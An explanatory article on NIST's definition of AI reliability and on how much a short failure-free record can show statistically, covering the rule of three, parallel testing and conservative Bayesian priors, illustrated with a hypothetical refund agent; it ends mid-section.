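# Reliability of AI systems: the NIST definition, and what a short track record can show

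## What NIST means by reliability, and how to make it measurable

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a thing to keep doing its job. A reliable pump runs from one service to the next without stopping, and a reliable brake works each time the driver presses the pedal. Engineers usually test for this by running many copies of one design for a long time and counting the failures. With AI systems, however, a company may release a chatbot or software agent to millions of people within a week and replace the underlying model a few months later. The record from those months can include a huge number of uses but still cover only one season, one set of customers and a version that no longer runs.

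A common reference for the meaning of "reliability" in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide released on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Companies have built their own procedures around it. In a February 2026 letter to the Commerce Department about the framework, the American Bankers Association and eight other trade groups praised the "common language" it gives everyone involved, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026).

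### The four parts of the definition

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over "a given time interval" and "under given conditions". The definition comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international standards vocabulary.

"As required" assumes that someone has specified what the system must do, in enough detail for a third person to tell whether it did. "Without failure" concerns the chance that the system gets through the whole interval with no failure at all, which is a much stricter standard than good average performance. A system's reliability therefore depends on the length of the interval, and is lower for a year than for a day. NIST adds that the period may be the system's entire lifetime. The conditions NIST has in mind are "the conditions of expected use",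 so a breakdown in a place where the operator never meant to use the system does not show that it is unreliable, though it may well have some other fault.

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee. On last year's requests, it works out the right amount almost every time. It is therefore accurate, which in NIST's vocabulary means that its results are close to the true values. But every Monday morning, when the weekend's requests arrive together, it stops partway through some of them, and those customers never hear back. Monday mornings are part of expected use, so the agent is unreliable even though it is accurate.

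The same agent may be resilient, which NIST defines as able to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. When the order database went down without warning one night, the agent waited and then resumed by itself. It is less robust. Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including uses nobody first anticipated, and the agent cannot read Portuguese, a language the shop never planned for. This does not affect its reliability, which covers only the stated conditions. The agent is also safe, or nearly so, because it can pay at most $200, and only to the card that bought the goods, so its mistakes hardly endanger anyone's life, health or property.

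Validity differs from all of these because it concerns evidence. NIST, borrowing from the quality standard ISO 9000, defines validation as confirmation through objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The shop has such evidence for the amounts but not for Monday mornings. A system can be reliable before anyone has shown that it is, which is probably the case for a good system in its third week of service.

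NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthy AI and draws it as the base for the other characteristics: safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. Its stated reason is that deploying systems that are inaccurate or unreliable, or that generalise poorly beyond their training, creates risks and increases existing ones. The example suggests why the other characteristics also depend on this base. An explanation of why the agent refused a refund is of little use if the agent may decide the same case differently tomorrow, and an auditor who finds its decisions fair one week can't assume they will be fair the next. Validity and reliability are not sufficient, however, since NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable.

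NIST does not say how reliable a system must be. It leaves the metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement. That is defensible for a guide meant to serve every sector, but it means NIST provides no reliability test for a system to pass. A vendor who calls a product reliable in NIST's sense still has to say which failures count, and give the probability that the product will run without them for a stated time under stated conditions.

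### Other standards, and a framework under revision

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, has a shorter definition, which ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024) quotes: the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This definition specifies no time interval or conditions, so it gives no basis for a measurement. Its emphasis on consistency can also lead away from NIST's meaning. An agent that correctly handles the same complaint from two customers but words its replies differently has met every requirement, yet someone could fairly call it inconsistent. An agent that makes the same mistake every time is fully consistent, and only the word "intended" excludes it. A later clause of the same standard is closer to NIST's meaning, describing a system that supplies the required predictions, recommendations and decisions correctly throughout its operation.

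The standards for software quality put the time and the conditions back into the definition, but they also broaden the term. In the quality model ISO/IEC 25010, which the reference page *Reliability* reproduces, reliability covers faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. ISO/IEC 25059, the counterpart for AI, also includes robustness, which NIST keeps separate. This broader sense is close to what engineers call dependability, which means that people can justifiably trust the service a system provides. Reliability in NIST's sense is only one part of dependability, so anyone who sees the word in a contract should check which of the two the parties meant.

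A sharper disagreement is over whether wrong answers count as reliability failures. *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, a proposal ISO/IEC circulated in October 2024, calls for a technical specification for measuring AI reliability statistically. It would estimate the chance of future failures from a system's failure logs, using established software measures such as the mean time between failures. It also states that reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe or robust. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's description of reliability as a goal for the "overall correctness" of operation. If the shop's log records only crashes and timeouts, an agent can pay out wrong sums all day without a failure being logged. A system that produces answers or decisions fails to perform as required mainly by being wrong, so a failure count that omits wrong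 outputs measures little more than uptime.

NIST may change its definition of reliability. The web version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, citing the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. That plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The trade groups that wrote in February 2026 expected "targeted modifications" and asked the department to preserve the core structure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note from April, keeps the characteristics of trustworthy AI as the 2023 framework defines them, but includes a plan to harmonise key terms between AI and infrastructure engineering. The administration has also begun calling AI "super intelligence". NIST's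 topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carried the new name after a change on 30 September 2026 but still listed the framework under the old one. NIST doesn't propose a new definition of reliability in any of these documents, so the 2023 wording stands for now.

### From the words to a number

To measure the refund agent's reliability, the shop has to write a failure rule before it looks at any results. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its operator required, as defined by that rule. Suppose the shop's rule says that the agent fails on a request if it pays a refund that the written policy does not allow, refuses one that the policy allows, pays the wrong amount, tells the customer something false about the policy, or leaves the request unanswered for 24 hours. Passing a case to an employee counts as success only for the kinds of case that the policy reserves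 for employees. Otherwise, an agent that passed every case to an employee would count as perfectly reliable.

The period is 30 days. The conditions are written requests in English, for orders of up to $200 placed on the shop's own site in the last 90 days. The order database must also be running, and the model, its instructions and the refund policy must not change. Similarly, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) lists "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" as the first component of its framework for examining how banks use AI, including in customer service.

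A demand is one occasion on which the system must perform, here one refund request from the first message to the close of the case. The probability of failure per demand, or pfd, is the chance that a randomly drawn demand ends in failure. The draw is from the operational profile, the mix of demands, users and conditions that the system meets in real use. With invented figures, the shop's profile might look like this:

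| Kind of request | pfd | Share in an ordinary month | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order, unused goods | 0.00025 | 80% | 60% |
| Part of an order, or discounted goods | 0.002 | 15% | 25% |
| Damaged or disputed goods | 0.01 | 5% | 15% |
| Overall pfd | | 0.001 | 0.00215 |

In an ordinary month the overall pfd is 0.80 × 0.00025 + 0.15 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one failure in a thousand requests. In January, when people return broken and unwanted presents, the pfd more than doubles, even though the agent is the same. A pfd therefore depends on both the system and how it is used, so a figure from one shop or season does not automatically apply to another.

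The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operation. If 1,000 requests arrive each day, a pfd of 0.001 gives a λ of one failure a day. The agent's exposure is the amount of operation that the shop observes. Over 30 days the exposure is 30,000 demands, so the shop should expect about 30 failures.

To get from there to reliability in NIST's sense, cut the interval t into many short steps of length Δt. Suppose that in every step the chance of a failure is λΔt, whatever happened before. The chance of passing through all t/Δt steps without one is (1 − λΔt) multiplied by itself t/Δt times, and as the steps shrink this approaches

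R(t) = exp(−λt).

The refund agent's reliability R is exp(−1), about 0.37, over one day and exp(−30), about one in ten trillion, over 30 days. On a literal reading of the definition, an agent that handles 99.9 per cent of requests correctly therefore has almost no reliability over a month. To have a 95 per cent chance of 30 days without a failure at this volume, it would need a pfd of about 1.7 in a million, nearly 600 times lower than its current rate.

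Few shops need a month without a single failure, and the same definition allows more sensible requirements. A shop can measure reliability per customer. Somebody who makes two requests in a year has a chance of 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, of getting through the year without a failure. The shop can also count grave failures separately, in line with NIST's remark that certain types of failure can cause greater harm. If one failure in ten costs the shop or the customer more than $100, the rate of such failures is 0.1 a day, and the chance of a month without one is exp(−3), about 5 per cent. Published reliability claims tend to be hard to compare because "99.9 per cent" may refer to requests, customers or days.

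The formula also holds only if failures occur independently and at a constant rate, which is often not true of software. Suppose all the agent's failures come from misreading the policy, which happens once every 30 days on average and spoils 30 requests before someone corrects it. The pfd is still 0.001, but the chance of a clean day is now exp(−1/30), about 0.97, and the chance of a clean fortnight is about 0.63. If the failures were independent, the chance of a clean fortnight would be less than one in a million. So two agents with the same pfd can have very different early records.

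### Where AI systems strain the definition

"As required" is hard to apply because no refund policy covers every case. A customer might return half of a gift set that someone else bought with a voucher, or write a message designed to trick the agent into paying. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the shop has to decide whether the outcome was a failure, and if it decides after seeing what the agent did, it will be tempted to decide in the agent's favour. It could have two employees judge every case separately by the written rule. But if they disagree about one request in 200, they disagree five times as often as an agent with a pfd of 0.001 fails, and the measured figure depends more on the judges than on the agent. The lower the failure rate a company wants to claim, the more precise its failure rule has to be. That precision is feasible for refunds but much harder to achieve for legal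 advice or essays, where the failure rule may set the limit on what anyone can measure.

A pfd is a probability, so it can be measured even when an agent's outputs vary. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which means the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that such variation makes incidents hard to reproduce. Because one correct answer doesn't establish how the agent will handle an identical request, some metrics for agents use repeated runs of one task. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, the same output for the same input, among the needs of critical infrastructure. Determinism makes faults easier to trace but not rarer, since a deterministic agent with a wrong rule for vouchers will get every voucher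 wrong.

Failures that nobody notices distort reliability figures more. People nearby notice when a pump stops, but an agent that pays $80 instead of the $60 it owed still sends a polite message and leaves an ordinary log entry. NIST says failures are difficult to detect partly because AI systems and their settings are complex. A security team may not catch them either, because a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* points out in its account of the same workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice of the workshop report, lists malfunctions and unintended actions alongside cyberattacks as incidents that organisations must manage. NIST has also published a separate report on the obstacles to monitoring AI in use.

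The shop would also miss a larger share of the refund agent's overpayments than of its wrongful refusals, because customers complain when they are wrongly refused but seldom when they are overpaid. If the shop hears of 40 per cent of failures, it would count only 12 of the 30 in a month and estimate a pfd of 0.0004 instead of 0.001. More exposure would not fix this, because after a year the shop would have a very precise estimate of only the failures that people report. It needs ground truth, an independently established correct answer, for at least a sample of cases before it can infer much about the agent from its count.

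The remaining term is the "item", and an AI system seldom stays the same for long. The supplier updates the model, the shop edits the instructions, or the refund policy changes. Under the shop's own conditions, each of these changes ends the 30-day interval. If the shop restarts the count every time, it may never complete a month, but if it keeps counting, it assumes what it wanted to find out, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

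When the rate changes over time, the sum of the rate over the interval replaces λt in the formula, giving R(t) = exp(−∫λ(u)du), with the integral running from 0 to t. If grave failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a day for 20 days and an update then raises the rate to 0.3 for the last 10 days of the month, the sum is 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. The chance of a month without a grave failure falls from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and the shop could not have foreseen this from the first 20 days. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop participants stressed that organisations need detailed records of which models, data sources and agents they have running. Without such records, a shop cannot tell which failures belong to which version.

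## Statistical theory: what a period without failure proves

Suppose an employee has checked the refund agent's first 1,000 requests against the shop's written rule and found no failure. Dividing failures by requests gives an estimated pfd of zero, which is too optimistic, because an agent with a pfd of 0.001 would have a 37 per cent chance of producing the same record.

Surgeons have the same difficulty with a new operation that hasn't yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths and sometimes no complications. It recommended a simple formula for the highest risk still compatible with such a record.

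### The rule of three

Let p be the pfd and n the number of demands, and assume that the demands are independent and all have the same p. One demand succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

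p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 requests without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for n above 30. For smaller n, it is better to solve the equation. After ten requests without a failure, the equation gives a bound of 26 per cent, while the shortcut gives 30 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the method. If the agent's true pfd were above 0.003, fewer than one in twenty trials of this size would have no failures. This does not mean the pfd has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.003, because that probability also depends on what the shop believed about the agent before the trial.

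The exact method of Clopper and Pearson is a small extension that covers records with a few failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a procedure for testing control programs trained by trial and error, uses it to set an upper bound on their failure probability. The bound is the p at which the chance of k or fewer failures in n trials equals the permitted error, here 5 per cent. When failures are rare, that chance depends almost entirely on m = np, the expected number of failures. For one failure the equation is e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74. For two it is e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, which gives m = 6.30. The bounds are therefore about 4.7/n and 6.3/n.

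| Target pfd | Demands needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures | Time at 1,000 demands a day, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 8 years |
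| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 630 million | 820 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 8,200 years |

The shop has to choose its column before the test starts. If it plans 3,000 requests but extends the test to 4,700 after one failure, the agent has two chances to pass. An agent with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

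Higher confidence requires a longer run without failure. At 99 per cent, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, asks for 4,600 failure-free demands to support a pfd of one in a thousand and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Some planners accept lower confidence. STAT COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, examined a popular "three times rule", under which a system passes if it fails no more than once in three times the target mean time between failures. Because this rule allows one failure, it gives 80 per cent confidence rather than the 95 per cent of the rule of three.

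*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the calculation to language models. The researchers had four models translate written descriptions into SysML v2, a formal notation for engineering designs. At the first attempt, 309 of 604 results conformed to the required standard. After the researchers returned the faulty results with the errors marked, all 604 eventually conformed. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5 per cent, but only for the mixture of models and the style of prompt that they tested. If each model handled a quarter of the cases, its 151 successes would show only that its own failure rate is below about 2 per cent. Failure here means that a result never conformed, so a result that conformed but described the wrong machine would count as a success.

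The rule can also be too pessimistic. Operators often watch for many kinds of failure, most of which have never happened. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes this situation in reliability engineering and safety certification. Suppose the shop watches for ten kinds of failure and sees none in 1,000 requests. Each kind has a bound of 0.3 per cent, and these add up to 3 per cent. But the requests contained no failure of any kind, so the bound for all ten together is still 0.3 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds.

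### A billionth, and 114 years of testing

The bottom rows of the table matter because some industries set targets that low. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the usual requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Similarly, an AI service that handles a billion requests a day with a pfd of one in a billion fails once a day on average.

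In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to confirm that a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, this target corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies of such a system side by side would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

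Even 114 years of testing isn't long enough, since that is only the expected wait for a failure. By the rule of three, the testers would need 30 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years of running 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli get the same 342 years by a different method. Their test stops at the third failure, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good system and a risk of about 1 per cent of accepting one that is ten times worse. Testers who stopped at the first failure would accept the worse system more than half the time.

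Regulators have dealt with this gap in different ways. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could confirm one. They prescribed good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidance, engineers could never assume a probability of failure on demand lower than one in ten thousand for safety-critical software, so the rest of the plant had to supply the remaining protection. The nuclear approach seems more honest because it limits the claim to a level that testing can confirm.

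### Why a record of repairs does not help much

The figure of 342 years applies when testers judge only the finished program. Developers have usually also seen earlier versions fail, repaired the faults and run the program again. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the lengthening times between these failures and extrapolate it to estimate the reliability of the latest version, which may have run for hardly any time.

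Butler and Finelli tried this on program A1, one of six from an earlier NASA experiment. Over six repairs, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. A straight line fits the logarithms of these probabilities reasonably well, and its slope implies that each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter. At 10 inputs a second, a 10-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the one-in-a-billion target allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^(−15) per input. If the fitted line held, the developers would reach that probability after removing 23 bugs.

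However, they have to find a bug before they can remove it. The 23rd bug causes a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so at 10 inputs a second the first failure would take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. A fault that causes frequent failures tends to appear early, so developers remove the worst faults first. Those that remain are harder to find, and removing one of them improves the program less. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364, so nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold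 gain. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The last repair is a more serious problem, because it may have introduced a new fault. Growth models mostly assume that repairs succeed, or average out the setbacks. Littlewood points out that one bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the program's earlier history contains no information about that damage. For critical systems, he would treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the repair.

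The difference can be large. A reliability handbook from NIST describes a prototype that failed 10 times in a 1,500-hour test, during which engineers corrected the cause of each failure. The first failures came at 5, 40 and 43 hours, the last two at 1,299 and 1,478, and the mean time between failures was about 148 hours. On Littlewood's rule only the 22 hours after the last failure count, and by the rule of three they support a mean time between failures of just 7 hours. The true figure is probably much closer to 148, but the engineers can say so only if they trust the last repair. That trust is harder to justify for an AI model than for a pump or an ordinary program. Fixing an ordinary bug changes a few lines of code, whereas retraining a language model can alter its answers to requests that it used to handle well.

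Developers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that testers can't establish this independence without observing the joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. A shop that uses a second language model to check its refund agent should expect the two models to share mistakes too, especially if they were trained on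 much the same text.

### Slow systems and parallel runs

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. The expected length of a test is roughly

D = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted chance of failure. A flight control system receives at least 10 inputs a second, and nobody can slow it down. But if a system receives one input a day and testers can run one in a tenth of a second, D falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. At one input a month it is 16 days. They did not expect this to help with the systems they cared about, since slow systems usually also take longer to process each input.

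Many AI tasks fit the exception better than anything they had in mind. A customer might ask the shop for two refunds a year, while the agent closes a case in about a minute. The supplier can also run far more than 10,000 copies if it pays for the computing. Supporting a pfd of one in a million takes 3 million cases without a failure, which 1,000 copies working in parallel could complete in about 50 hours.

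Someone still has to judge the results, as Butler and Finelli noted of their own exception. At two minutes a case, checking 3 million refunds takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one employee. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is about the test harness, the software that feeds in the cases, and the oracle, whatever decides if an answer is right. If the oracle is a language model that misreads the same clause of the refund policy as the agent does, the supplier can run a billion cases without finding the error.

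The cases must also resemble real ones. Three million refund requests written by a program may leave out the things real customers do that confuse the agent. And some tasks won't speed up, such as a negotiation that lasts three weeks because people take days to reply. So parallel running suits short, self-contained tasks with an easy, trustworthy check. It is much less useful for long real-world jobs, where failures may also do more harm. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits, such as one in ten thousand, that other writers had attributed to them. They think the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly collect about it.

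### Even odds

NIST defines reliability over a time interval, so an operator may care more about the chance of getting through the next month without a failure than about the highest possible pfd. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this chance in 1993 for an observer who has only the record to go on. They treat the failure rate λ as unknown and start from a uniform prior, which gives every value of λ the same weight. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability of that record at a given λ is exp(−λt₀). Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling so that the total is one gives the updated belief, t₀ × exp(−λt₀), in which high failure rates are unlikely but still possible.

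At a given λ, the chance of a further time t without failure is exp(−λt). Averaging this over the updated belief gives

R(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) × t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A system that has run for a month without failing has an even chance of running for another month. For a 95 per cent chance of a clean month, the observer would first need 19 clean months.

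Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour the same weight as one between zero and one, and its total weight is infinite, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution. The infinite weight doesn't matter much. If the observer counts demands instead of hours, a proper distribution can spread belief evenly over every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 1. After n clean demands, the chance that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 1,000 clean demands followed by another 1,000, this is again almost exactly one half.

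The first defect matters because nobody who launches a refund agent thinks it is as likely as not to fail on most requests. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also asked what an observer with real prior beliefs would need. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the system has passed a 1,000-hour test without failing. To reach that even chance, the observer must have believed before the test that the system had a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. The test added only four percentage points. Almost all of the observer's confidence predates the test, and the observer has to be able to defend it. Conservative Bayesian inference is one attempt to make that defence easier. It requires only a few prior beliefs and assumes the worst about the rest.

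### What counts as a short record

Suppose that a million shops like this one, each with 1,000 requests a day, use the same agent. Whether the agent's first day is a short record depends on what its supplier counts. The calendar time is one day, but the exposure is a billion requests, more than a single shop would receive in 2,700 years. The checked exposure, the number of requests for which someone has compared the output with ground truth, may be 1,000.

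If every failure were detected, exposure would be the right measure and the supplier would learn very quickly. A failure that affects one request in a million would occur about 42 times in the first hour. Six hours without a failure would put an upper bound of about one in 80 million on the pfd. A large service can come close to this for failures that are immediately obvious, such as a crash or a payment that the bank rejects.

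For wrong answers that look right, only checked outputs count as evidence. A sample of 1,000 without a failure puts an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the pfd. At a billion requests a day, that bound allows 3 million failures a day, and a service failing that often would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty. The bound is the same whether the 1,000 checked outputs come from 10,000 requests or a billion.

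If customers complain about a fraction d of all failures, and the supplier receives no complaints in n demands, then 3/n is a bound on p × d, so the bound on p is 3/(n × d). A shop that hears of 40 per cent of its failures would need 7,500 requests without a complaint to match 3,000 checked requests without a failure. For overpayments, d might be 1 per cent or one in a million, and a supplier that doesn't know d can't put a bound on p, however many customers it has.

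Medical researchers know that a lack of reported harm may only mean that few people looked for it or reported it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study reports no harm from a treatment, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. *Missing data as data* compares a city in which 99 per cent of people report that they had no burglary with one in which only 10 per cent do and the rest say nothing. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official drug-safety guidance advises against calculating how common a side effect is from the reports that people happen to send in. An AI company that cites millions of users and few complaints is relying on much the same kind of report.

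### How the usable exposure shrinks

Checking more outputs helps, but they may not all count. Suppose the supplier checks 1,000 requests a day for 90 days, from September to November, and finds no failure. For those 90,000 cases, the rule of three gives a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below one in 30,000.

The supplier replaced the underlying model 30 days ago. Under Littlewood's rule for repaired programs, the 60,000 earlier cases don't count because they concern a different item, which leaves 30,000 cases and a bound of one in 10,000. If the supplier changes the model every month and keeps checking at the same pace, the current version's record can never give a bound below one in 10,000.

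Some failures also take time to appear. When the agent accepts a forged postage receipt, the refund looks correct to the person checking it until the parcel fails to arrive, perhaps 10 days later. For failures like this, the last 10 days of checks do not count yet, which leaves 20,000 cases and a bound of about one in 6,700. A fast-growing service has to exclude a larger share of its cases. If use doubles every month and harm takes two months to appear, then after three months only a seventh of the exposure is old enough to count.

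The rule of three also requires independent demands. Suppose the supplier collected the remaining 20,000 cases by choosing 1,000 shops and checking 20 requests from each. If the agent's errors come mainly from misreading a particular shop's policy, the 20 requests from one shop tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, they count as one observation, so the supplier has only 1,000 independent cases and is back to a bound of 0.3 per cent. It can avoid this by drawing requests at random from all million shops.

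Random drawing doesn't help when failures come in spells. The agent that misreads its policy about once a month has a 63 per cent chance of a clean fortnight, despite its pfd of 0.001. A shop that checked all 14,000 requests in such a fortnight would calculate an upper bound of about 0.0002, a fifth of the true pfd. The method is supposed to give a bound below the true pfd at most 5 per cent of the time, but here it would do so 63 per cent of the time. The shop should count days instead of requests. Fourteen days without a spell give an upper bound of 3/14 spells a day. At 30 spoiled requests a spell and 1,000 requests a day, that means a pfd of up to 0.0064. But a shop that has never had a spell can only guess how many requests one would spoil.

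None of the supplier's 90 days fell in January, when the mix of requests is different. If a tenth of the year's requests arrive then, the record alone is compatible with an agent that fails on every January request, and so has a pfd of about 10 per cent over the year. That is implausible, but only because of what we know about how the agent works, or about other years and other systems. Littlewood describes how engineers intensively tested the protection software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, before the station was licensed. Their test cases were not statistically representative of the demands the software would meet in operation, so they could not calculate a pfd from the results. Experts weighed the tests together with the other evidence and agreed to claim a pfd of one in a thousand, when the original requirement had been one in ten thousand.

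The same arithmetic applies to miles as to requests. It produced the estimate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers. A fleet could collect those miles quickly too, by driving many cars at once in a sunny city, but it would still have no record of driving on snow.

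## Knowledge from before release: design evidence, earlier versions and priors

The rule of three uses only the operating record, but a shop that adopts a refund agent usually knows more. The supplier has tested the agent, an earlier version may have handled refunds for months, and ordinary software blocks any payment above $200. Bayes' theorem combines this knowledge with the record. The shop must first express the knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each pfd the agent might have.

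Suppose the shop requires a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000. Two employees, Ana and Ben, have read the supplier's test reports, and both are 90 per cent confident that the pfd is 1 in 10,000. If it isn't, Ana expects a serious flaw and a pfd of 1 in 100, while Ben expects the agent to narrowly miss the requirement, with a pfd of 1 in 900. The agent then handles 1,000 checked requests without a failure. Ana and Ben each multiply their prior by the chance of a clean record and rescale, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation.

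| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the pfd is 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a clean record at that pfd | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Prior probability of the worse pfd | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a clean record at the worse pfd | 0.00004 | 0.33 |
| Remaining doubt that the agent meets the requirement | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 26 |

Ana and Ben read the same reports and saw the same record, yet Ben's doubt is more than 7,000 times larger. The whole difference comes from how each filled in the last 10 per cent, a choice neither could defend with evidence.

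Even with ready-made priors, the result depends on which one is chosen. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) compares two of them using the RAND Corporation's estimate of 275 million miles for driverless cars. A uniform prior gives the same answer as RAND's method to within one mile. The Jeffreys prior, also commonly used to represent a lack of prior knowledge, puts more weight on very low and very high rates. It reduces the required distance to about 176 million miles, roughly 100 million fewer than the uniform prior.

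### One stated belief and the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) works without a fully specified prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed starting from a single expert belief, such as "I am 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and CBI uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

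Before the system has operated, the worst prior puts 99 per cent of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1 per cent on a system that always fails, so the expert must allow a 1.05 per cent chance of failure on the next demand. Fifty demands without a failure rule out a system that always fails, and the figure drops to 0.057 per cent, close to the original claim of 1 in 2,000.

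A shop more often wants to know how confident it can be that the agent meets a requirement. Call the required pfd b, the developers' more ambitious target ε, and the prior confidence that they reached the target θ. For a clean record, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the pfds that meet the target, this one makes a clean record least likely and so gains least from it. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where an inadequate agent is most likely to produce a clean record by luck. Ben's prior was nearly the worst possible. After n clean demands, the confidence is

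θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For small pfds, setting this to 95 per cent gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε).

With Ana and Ben's figures, n is about 830, against 3,000 under the rule of three.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and this rate is the value of b. The developers' target is 100 times lower. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the vehicle meets this target, the company needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The other rows below come from the same formula.

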